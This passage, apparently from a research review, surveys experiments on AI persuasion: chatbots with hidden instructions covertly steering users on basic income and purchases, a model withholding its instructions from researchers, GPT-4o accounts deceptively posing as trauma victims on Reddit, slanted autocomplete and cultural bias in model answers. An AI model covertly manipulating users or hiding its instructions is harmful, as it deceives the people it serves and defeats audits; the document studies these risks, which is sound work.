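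Velez and colleagues also checked whether people whose conversations gave the model more openings to raise basic income changed their opinions more. To predict these openings, they replayed each participant's conversations from before the experiment with the hidden instruction and counted how often the model raised basic income. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but did not change their opinions more.

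This last test is weaker than it sounds, because the two thirds differed by only about one brief mention per person. The stealth group averaged 1.2 persuasive conversations. If each contributed equally to the effect of 0.034 SD, one more would add about 0.03 SD, which the test was too imprecise to detect. The difference between the stealth arguments' effect on the people they reached (0.07 SD) and the overt conversation's effect (0.36 SD) is better evidence that the stealth arguments were weak.

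### What users noticed and what audits could detect

Some participants seem to have noticed the stealth persuasion. Compared with the control group, the stealth group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD higher on bias. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. These differences equal 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale and are only just significant after correction for the number of questions. The groups did not differ detectably in their trust in the chatbot or in the number of messages they sent.

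The overt persuasion was far easier to notice. Participants rated that conversation 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD higher on bias, than the control group rated its conversation about autumn. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company faces a trade-off, because arguing more often or more forcefully would persuade more people but would also be easier to notice and could drive users away.

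Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted chatbots about purchases and personal problems. Some of the chatbots had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and these shifted participants' preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Yet 79% to 87% of participants called these chatbots helpful with purchases, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one. User complaints are therefore not a reliable way to detect this kind of steering.

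Outside auditors may do better, because stealth persuasion has to appear in the chatbot's answers. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot with the hidden instruction argued its assigned side an average of 1.21 times per participant, compared with about 0.01 for the unmodified one. Auditors who regularly sent a chatbot the same questions about jobs and taxes could notice if it suddenly began to mention basic income. Asking the chatbot about its instructions would be less useful, since DeepSeek did not reveal its instructions when the researchers asked in a test.

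An audit could still miss the direction of the persuasion, because this chatbot argued for basic income with some users and against it with others, so its answers might look balanced on average. Auditors would need test accounts that represent users with different political views and have enough conversation history for a chatbot to tailor its arguments. A company that wanted to push all its users to the left or right would be easier to catch, because it would have to change answers on many subjects in the same direction.

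### How far the result extends

Stealth persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would usually be, because few people have firm views on basic income, and the researchers paid participants to keep talking and added features that steered conversations towards economics. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a presidential election.

Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The researchers deliberately kept the instruction restrained. They did not use post-training to make the models more persuasive, and they did not direct web searches to biased sources. Participants had been using the chatbot for only about four weeks. They also knew they were in a study and had agreed that they might see persuasive information. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning of this kind makes people harder to persuade. Participants were also more politically engaged than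 other voters. About 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 72% of registered voters in the three states. Going by Zaller's argument, politically engaged people are probably harder to persuade.

The models themselves were persuasive enough. Before the launch, the researchers tested them on 1,000 people recruited through Prolific. A single overt conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Both effects are well above the 0.36 SD in the main experiment, perhaps because paid survey-takers are easier to persuade than voters recruited by email, though the two tests may have differed in other ways.

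A side experiment suggests that the chatbot could persuade people without disclosure when the subject did come up. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half of them, chosen at random, talked to a model with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and steer web searches towards favourable evidence. The rest talked to a model instructed to give a balanced account.

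The one-sided chatbot moved attitudes by 0.168 SD (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), about five times the stealth effect on basic income. The effect came mainly from people becoming less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful. It fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and to 0.03 SD, no longer significant, after about nine weeks. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, but it suggests that the stealth effect was small partly because the chatbot could only raise basic income briefly in conversations about something else.

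Experiments on shopping have had similar results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, without telling them that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books. These participants had asked for help with a decision, so the chatbot did not have to wait for a chance to persuade them. The closest political equivalent is a user who asks for help deciding how to vote, but only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

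### What it costs to persuade a voter

A campaign that does not own a popular chatbot has to pay to get people to talk to one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated this cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In their first survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points after five weeks.

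The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting effect on that person. The researchers found the cost of a conversation by recruiting people in three ways and including the cost of running the model.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
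| Chatbot, people recruited on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |

For Prolific, for example, $2.39 ÷ 0.05 is about $48. The published version of the study gives a range of $48 to $75, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

Chatbots appear to have an advantage because Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot would keep its full experimental effect in a real campaign, but that an advertisement would keep only 1% of its effect, since viewers at home pay less attention. They had asked 12 experts what share of an advertisement's effect would remain, and the lowest answer was 1%, while the median was 14%. At 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. If the chatbot's effect also shrank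 to 14%, a persuaded voter recruited through Prolific would cost about $340.

Chatbots may well keep more of their experimental effect than advertisements, since someone who answers a chatbot is paying attention. The cheapest chatbot would need to keep at least 48% of its effect to break even with the $100 advertisement. The researchers also found that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people on Prolific. But the models in these experiments are now old, and Chen, Kalla and Le later found newer ones more persuasive than a campaign video. The estimate of $48 to $75 is therefore too uncertain to show which method is cheaper.

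The number of people the chatbot can reach is a firmer limit. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so persuading 5% of them would yield 5,500 votes. On Meta's platforms, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering $1, and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That estimate may be too high, because the advertisements came from a university, which people tend to trust more than other senders.

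### Do laboratory results carry over to real campaigns?

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects outside experiments and found almost none. Tadepalli agrees with Simon that attention is a major obstacle. In the 2026 American midterms, a few campaigns used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long exchanges.

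Tadepalli's other evidence is less direct. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. However, AI-generated advertisements would probably have as small an effect as other advertisements. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Tadepalli also notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on influence operations reached a substantial real audience. That report covers only operations OpenAI had detected, and the most successful ones may be harder to find.

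Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, partly agree. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) estimates that today's AI is somewhere between an ordinary person and a typical professional at real-world persuasion, which goes well beyond single conversations to include building relationships and leading movements. Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the laboratory results.

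Linch also argues that experiments can understate what AI can do, because researchers are not supposed to lie to participants. A team in Zurich did lie, secretly posting arguments by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, compared with about the 78th percentile when paid raters judged the same model's arguments for OpenAI. This is evidence of covert persuasion outside the laboratory, but the people on the forum had asked for opposing arguments, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

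The more serious objection concerns future systems. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks AI could soon be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, perhaps through lasting relationships and social pressure as well as better arguments. If people come to rely on a chatbot as a friend, getting their attention will no longer be much of a problem.

There is some evidence that people form such attachments. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports studies by the UK AI Security Institute in which people increasingly sought a chatbot's company while enjoying it less. The attachment was strongest when the chatbot was moderately eager to build a relationship. It is less clear whether attachment makes people easier to persuade about politics. In the eight-week experiment, people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060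 SD and the others by 0.021 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

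## Writing with a biased autocomplete

An autocomplete tool can lead users to write arguments themselves, rather than presenting arguments to them as a persuasive chatbot does. Such tools, including those in Gmail and Google Docs, suggest the next words as someone types, and the user can accept them with a keystroke. In experiments with deliberately slanted suggestions, writers' opinions moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Warning people about the slant did not prevent the shift.

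### The 2023 experiment

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large test of a biased autocomplete. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When a writer paused for about a second and a half, the assistant continued the sentence in grey text, which the writer could accept word by word.

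Hidden instructions made the model argue to half of these participants that social media is good for society, and to the other half that it is bad. When writers argued the opposite, the model tended to suggest text that agreed with them, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Judges later rated 86% of the full sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended side.

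People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue its side in their posts. In a later survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The favourable assistant shifted survey answers by 0.22 SD, and the critical one by 0.19 SD. The effect on the posts was much larger, at 0.5 SD, so people did not fully adopt the views they had written down.

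Haste explains only part of the shift. Paid participants might accept suggestions just to finish sooner, and the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds shifted almost twice as far as those of people who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers' posts still shifted clearly, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

The experiment covered only one topic. The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have made them stick to it. Instead, they asked participants afterwards what they had thought before. The assistant had influenced those answers too, so they were an imperfect baseline.

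### Two experiments on five more issues

Some of the same researchers addressed these weaknesses in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). They preregistered both, which means they recorded their plans before collecting the data. The table compares these experiments with the 2023 one.

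| | 2023 | 2026, first experiment | 2026, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Issue | Social media | Standardized testing in schools | Death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Slant of suggestions | For or against | For testing | Liberal or conservative, depending on the issue |
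| Compared with | People writing unaided | People writing unaided, and people who read a list of the arguments | People writing unaided, and each person's opinion weeks earlier |
| Shift in opinion | About 0.2 SD | Nearly 0.5 points on a five-point scale | Towards the assistant's side, with no shift among people writing unaided |

The suggestions in the first experiment were about 24 words long, according to Dolan (2026) in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the second experiment. After a participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

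After writing, participants answered the essay question on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes). In the first experiment, the researchers mixed this question with unrelated ones to disguise the study's purpose. Science News reports a shift of almost half a point for the whole study, without separating the two experiments. This is about the same as the effect of one overt conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues (0.49 points, or 0.36 SD). If opinions on standardized testing are similarly spread out, the effect in the first experiment was larger than the one in 2023.

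The second experiment is better evidence that individuals changed their minds, because it has a real baseline for each person. It also shows that the effect extends beyond subjects on which people have only mild views, since many Americans have long-held opinions about the death penalty.

### Why the suggestions might change opinions

Learning new arguments does not account for the autocomplete's whole effect on opinions. In the first experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had a third group read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments and then write unaided. The list moved opinions less than the autocomplete did. The two treatments differed in several ways, and the comparison does not show which differences mattered. People saw the list once, before they began writing, while the suggestions kept appearing and continued the writer's own sentences.

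Another explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to hold a view because they have expressed it. Psychologists have proposed several ways this could happen. People may change their opinions because contradicting what they wrote is uncomfortable (cognitive dissonance), or they may infer their opinions from what they wrote (self-perception). Writing one side's arguments may also make those arguments easier to recall when they answer a survey question (biased scanning). Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

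The assistant shifted opinions even among people who accepted none of its words, who were about 30% of those given an assistant in the first experiment. These people chose to accept nothing, so comparing them with the control group is not fully randomized. But their choice probably made the effect harder to detect. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none would tend to include more people who disagreed with it.

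Suggestions could also influence writers by directing their attention. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them. When a suggestion appeared, many had stopped developing their own ideas and started judging whether they agreed with it. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". People felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't control which ideas the tool offered.

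The same researchers reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as addiction or loneliness, had about four times the odds of writing about it. When the researchers counted only the words people had written themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. People's own choice of topic may explain part of this association, because the model continued whatever they had begun, so someone writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. However, the researchers had assigned people at random to the favourable or the critical assistant, and the two groups' essays differed in their topics, so the tool did influence what people wrote about.

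Finally, people may treat a suggestion as expert or common opinion. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of participants who agreed with the assistant called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. But Jakesch and colleagues found little sign in participants' comments that they felt obliged to go along with the assistant. None of these experiments varied how expert or popular the suggested view appeared.

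Self-persuasion and attention are especially hard to separate, because a suggestion that draws a writer's attention to an argument also makes the writer more likely to express it. An experiment could separate them by showing people slanted suggestions about the death penalty while they write about something else. If their opinions on the death penalty still shifted, that would show that people can be swayed without writing the argument themselves.

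### Unnoticed bias and failed warnings

About three-quarters of the people given a biased assistant in the 2026 study called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. Most also denied that it had influenced them. In 2023, only 10% of people who agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were not reasonable and balanced. This question measures awareness of bias only roughly, because someone could find an argument reasonable and still notice that it takes one side.

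In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*). Neither reduced the shift in opinion. The experiment could have missed a small benefit because its 1,097 participants were spread over four issues and several conditions. The researchers had expected warnings to work, as they have against misinformation and, in other experiments, against persuasive chatbots.

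The difference from chatbots may arise because people can discount a chatbot's argument as someone else's, which is harder once the argument is part of their own essay. The warnings' failure is also some evidence against the idea that people defer to the tool as an expert, since a warning that it is biased should make them defer to it less. Williams-Ceci suggested that warnings might have to appear beside the biased suggestions as people write, but the experiments did not test this.

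Changing the tool's design may be more promising. Bhat and colleagues propose using a sidebar for suggestions that could change a writer's argument, offering several alternatives, and reserving inline suggestions for sentences whose direction is already clear. Naaman writes down some thoughts before asking AI for help.

### Imposed slant, short tasks and unknown persistence

The researchers deliberately gave the suggestions a strong slant. In everyday use, suggestions on a political subject would usually be less consistent, and the effect would probably be smaller. The experiments therefore show what a company could do if it wanted to influence its users, rather than what existing tools do.

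The tasks were also short and had no consequences. In 2023, the whole session took about six minutes on average. People might resist more when writing something that matters to them, but a trial with professionals suggests that expertise does not reliably protect against influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect analyse data with an AI agent that was secretly assigned a random preference between two defensible options at each decision. On four decisions, the specialists took the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. However, the agent argued for its preferences, so the trial was closer to a persuasive conversation than to autocomplete.

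No one knows how long the effect lasts. The 2026 experiments measured opinions only shortly after people had finished writing. In the British experiments, well under half of a conversation's effect remained after a month. Opinions that people have put into their own words might last longer, and daily use might reinforce them, but neither has been shown. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. The 2026 experiments cannot show how likely that is, because they did not measure votes or whether the changes in opinion lasted.

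### Slant in ordinary writing tools

Standard models also change the opinions in people's texts when nobody has asked them to. For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve Twitter posts or draft posts from short arguments while preserving the original voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and counted only edits that stayed on the original side of the question. Google's Gemma 3 moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Most other models showed similar patterns.

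The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of this shift may reflect a tendency towards positive wording rather than a political preference. The slant correlated only loosely (0.41) with the models' answers when asked for their opinions. On atheism, the models' answers were favourable, but their edits made users' posts less favourable. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit. The researchers imitated the kind of post-improvement tool that LinkedIn offered for more than two years before discontinuing it in 2026, but they did not test LinkedIn's own.

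In a British study, the direction of the change depended on the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people to write paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writer could edit the result. Readers who did not know how the texts were produced rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on 100-point scales, based on the AI versions than based on the original paragraphs.

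Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions and preferred the AI versions to their own paragraphs 63% of the time. They had already written down their own thoughts, so Naaman's precaution of doing that first may not be enough. In a follow-up, disclaimers that AI can make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on editing or preferences. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not help either. Generating several versions and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the exaggeration by 55%, but writers then preferred the AI text only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without this step. Companies that want people to like their writing tools therefore have little incentive to adopt this method.

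Neither study measured whether the writers' own opinions changed, but Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions persuaded readers more than human ones, by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The advantage was 2.9 points for the texts that AI had changed most and undetectable for those it had changed least.

### From one text to a whole network

Small edits could have a larger effect if people keep reading and responding to one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied this with a standard model of social influence, in which each person repeatedly combines an original opinion with the opinions that others appear to express:

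new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion seen in others' posts

Here λ is stubbornness, from 0 to 1. The AI moves each post part of the way towards a fixed position of its own, and m is the weight that the writer's opinion keeps. If everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn and has the same total influence, the final shift in average opinion is

final shift = first shift × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)]

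Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the AI's position is 0.80 and m is 0.9. If the AI edits everyone's post once, the average expressed opinion moves by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7 ÷ 0.37, or about 1.9, so people's average opinion eventually moves by about 0.076. The multiplier is larger when people are less stubborn.

The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the slant they had measured in Gemma's edits. When 60% of users edited all their posts on abortion, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the first one. That is the highest figure across a range of assumptions about the users, and because it is a ratio, both shifts could be small. The simulation also assumes that people move towards whatever they read. Under Zaller's account of persuasion, many would reject posts that conflict with their existing views,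 and the slant would spread less.

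## Cultural values in model answers

Ordinary writing tools can change the opinions in a text without being asked to, and they may also change the cultural values it expresses. A model has a cultural bias if its answers are systematically closer to the values of some societies than to those of others. Researchers usually test for this by giving models questions from international surveys.

Audits have repeatedly found cultural bias in language models' answers, and a few small experiments have found that AI suggestions reflecting another culture change what people write. There is only indirect evidence that these answers or suggestions change public opinion.

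### Placing a model on a cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew a well-known map of the world's cultures from ten survey questions on subjects such as religion, trust in other people and respect for authority. Each country gets two scores based on its answers. One score runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality.

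To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same ten questions and put its answers through the same formula. They then measure the straight-line distance to each country:

distance = √[(difference in self-expression score)² + (difference in secular score)²]

Suppose a model scores 1.5 for self-expression and 0.8 for secular values. A country with scores of 1.2 and 1.2 is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 away from the model. A country with scores of −0.9 and −1.0 is √(2.4² + 1.8²) = 3.0 away, so the model's answers fit the first country much better.

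In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, updated 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues used this method to compare five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with 107 countries and territories. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and furthest from those of countries in the map's African-Islamic region. The researchers averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew before they could do so.

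Tao and colleagues also told each model that it was an average person born and living in a particular country. With the three later models, this brought the answers closer to those of people in that country in 71% to 81% of cases. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

| Country | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
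| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country removed most of the gap between GPT-4o's answers and Jordan's values, but it created a large gap for Finland, whose values the model had matched closely by default.

When Tao and colleagues named no country, they told the model it was "an average human being" or something similar. Taken literally, this is an instruction to answer as a typical person would, and most people do not share the values of Finns. The results may therefore reflect the model's poor guess about the average person rather than its own values.

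### Advice on personal dilemmas

People ask chatbots for advice much more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on ten dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has to choose between a job abroad and caring for ageing parents. In another, a family is pressing someone to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts represented users from ten countries through the language used, a sentence such as "I am from India", or both.

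Two other models scored the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist, putting family and community first) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with a benchmark for each country, calculated from the World Values Survey, and found that the answers were on average 0.76 points more individualist. The gap was widest for dilemmas about marriage and women's careers. The answers were slightly more collectivist than the benchmark for a dilemma about challenging a manager, where the models tended to advise caution.

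The gap was largest for Nigeria and negative for Japan. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. The averages in the table, calculated from the paper's data, show how much of each gap comes from the answers and how much from the benchmark. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Country | Average score of answers | Survey benchmark | Gap |
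|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The models gave Nigerian and Japanese users fairly similar advice. About nine-tenths of the difference between the two countries' gaps comes from the benchmarks, which have serious weaknesses. For four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's benchmark is 5, the highest possible value. A national average could reach 5 only if everyone gave the most extreme answer, so the rescaling seems to have exaggerated the differences between countries.

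The paper also appears to mislabel some of the survey questions. It treats question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce and question 71 as a measure of deference to authority. In the survey's questionnaire, question 45 asks whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, and question 71 asks about confidence in the government.

The audit is better evidence about the advice itself. One of the two judges gave the answers an average score of about 4.6 out of 5 for emphasis on personal autonomy. The models did adapt to some users, giving much less individualist advice to Indians than to Americans. But the judges knew which country each user came from, which may have affected their scores, and they agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58).

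### Naming a country or changing the language

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt mentions a country. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering seven languages and 13 countries. For each question, they measured the gap between the model's answer and real respondents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. With plain English questions, the average gap was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt narrowed the gap, with negative numbers where it widened.

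| Model | Local language, no country | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best with every model except Claude. It narrowed GPT-5.4's gap by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the model gave a single answer to each question while people in any country disagree. Gemini gave no usable answer to about a fifth of the questions when asked for a prediction, so its result is less complete than the others.

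GPT-5.4 can therefore predict Egyptian opinion, for example, better than its answers to a user who mentions being from Egypt would suggest. That doesn't mean those answers should move towards Egyptian majority opinion, since many Egyptians disagree with it and may not want a chatbot to assume they agree. The prompts improved the fit most on religion, gender roles and work, and less on the more political topics of democracy and trust in institutions.

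Translating the questions without naming a country helped only Gemini, and only slightly. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) got a more favourable result in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*. They had eight models give a percentage for each possible answer to 144 survey questions, then scored how closely these matched the real percentages, with 1 being a perfect match. If a model gives 70% for "yes" on a yes-or-no question and the real figure is 50%, the score is 0.80.

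Using the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons across ten countries. The improvements were modest. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, and to 0.859 when the prompt also told the model to answer as a Chinese person.

Differences in the two teams' methods could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues asked for percentages rather than a single answer, and chose countries where the survey had used only one language. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a model's answers in Arabic, for example, with those of Arabic speakers in several countries at once. The people and institutions that publish in a language, including governments, also affect what a model learns from it.

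Researchers disagree about whether models reflect the culture of the country where they were built. Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *AI models as cultural beings* that ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot each leaned towards the norms and values of its home country. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched opinion best in the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895), and worst in Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788).

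In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested three smaller models, from the United States, Poland and China. None of them fitted its home country best, and the Chinese model did worst of all on Chinese respondents. They also retrained the Polish model on the five demographic groups it matched worst. This reduced the measured bias by 16.8%, but the worst-matched groups changed from older Americans to older Chinese people. Correcting a model for some groups can make it worse for others.

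### Do models have stable values?

Critics doubt that a questionnaire designed for people can measure anything stable in a model. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) reviews this dispute before presenting its own test. One concern is that the order of the options may affect a model's answers. The paper cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the option in one particular position up to 92% of the time.

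Models may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Personality questionnaires often include opposites, such as "I am usually calm" and "I am often nervous", and people who agree with one tend to reject the other. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on the two kinds of statement were negatively correlated among people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively correlated among models (0.61 to 0.81). A model that agrees with everything could therefore seem to hold firm values on a questionnaire without opposites.

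Fixed options can also force a model to take a side it would not take in its own words. When GPT-4 answered six questions freely for CDEval, an earlier test, five of the answers were balanced. Researchers disagree about whether forced choices generally make cultural differences look larger or smaller.

Some results are more stable than these examples suggest. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's scores for each country barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between the old and new scores. This may be because they asked the models to give a percentage for every option, so a model could not just pick the first or last one.

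Didenko and colleagues' own test consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options, based on the two dimensions of the cultural map. They gave it to 20 models and checked whether the results held when they changed the subject, the role the model played, the language, or the amount of randomness in its answers. The models' ranking was much more stable than expected by chance, but their scores were less stable. The models chose the more secular or freedom-minded option about 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, compared with 57% when acting on a user's behalf.

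Ranking models by how secular they are is therefore safer than stating how secular any one of them is. Even the ranking was reliable mainly at the top and bottom. T-Lite, a Russian model, moved from 19th place to 4th on one dimension when its role changed.

The order of the answers could skew the test's results. The secular or freedom-minded option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios that the researchers could classify automatically, so a model that favours the second option would look more liberal than it is. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the researchers no longer have enough detail to say how small an effect it could have detected. They also did not give the scenarios to people, so the scores do not show which countries the models resemble.

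A model's questionnaire answers may also be weak predictors of how it behaves elsewhere. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 14 models in which the typical correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. They also cite a study by Kovač and colleagues in which the values that models expressed correlated only weakly (below 0.3) with their choices in a donation task. Any one model's position on the cultural map is therefore weak evidence of what it will tell users. The general lean towards Western values is more credible because it appears in tests with different models, questions and formats.

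### Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether a model's cultural lean affects what its users write. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short texts in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a short email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned participants to write unaided or with a GPT-4o autocomplete tool that suggested up to ten words at a time.

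The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not instructed it to favour Western subjects. On average, about 53% of the text in Indian participants' essays came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

To compare the texts, the researchers used software that turns each one into a long list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when both groups wrote unaided and 0.54 when both used the tool. To find out which group had moved, the researchers also compared Indians who used the tool with Americans who wrote unaided, and Americans who used it with Indians who wrote unaided. The tool brought Indian writing 0.22 SD closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 SD closer to unaided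 Indian writing.

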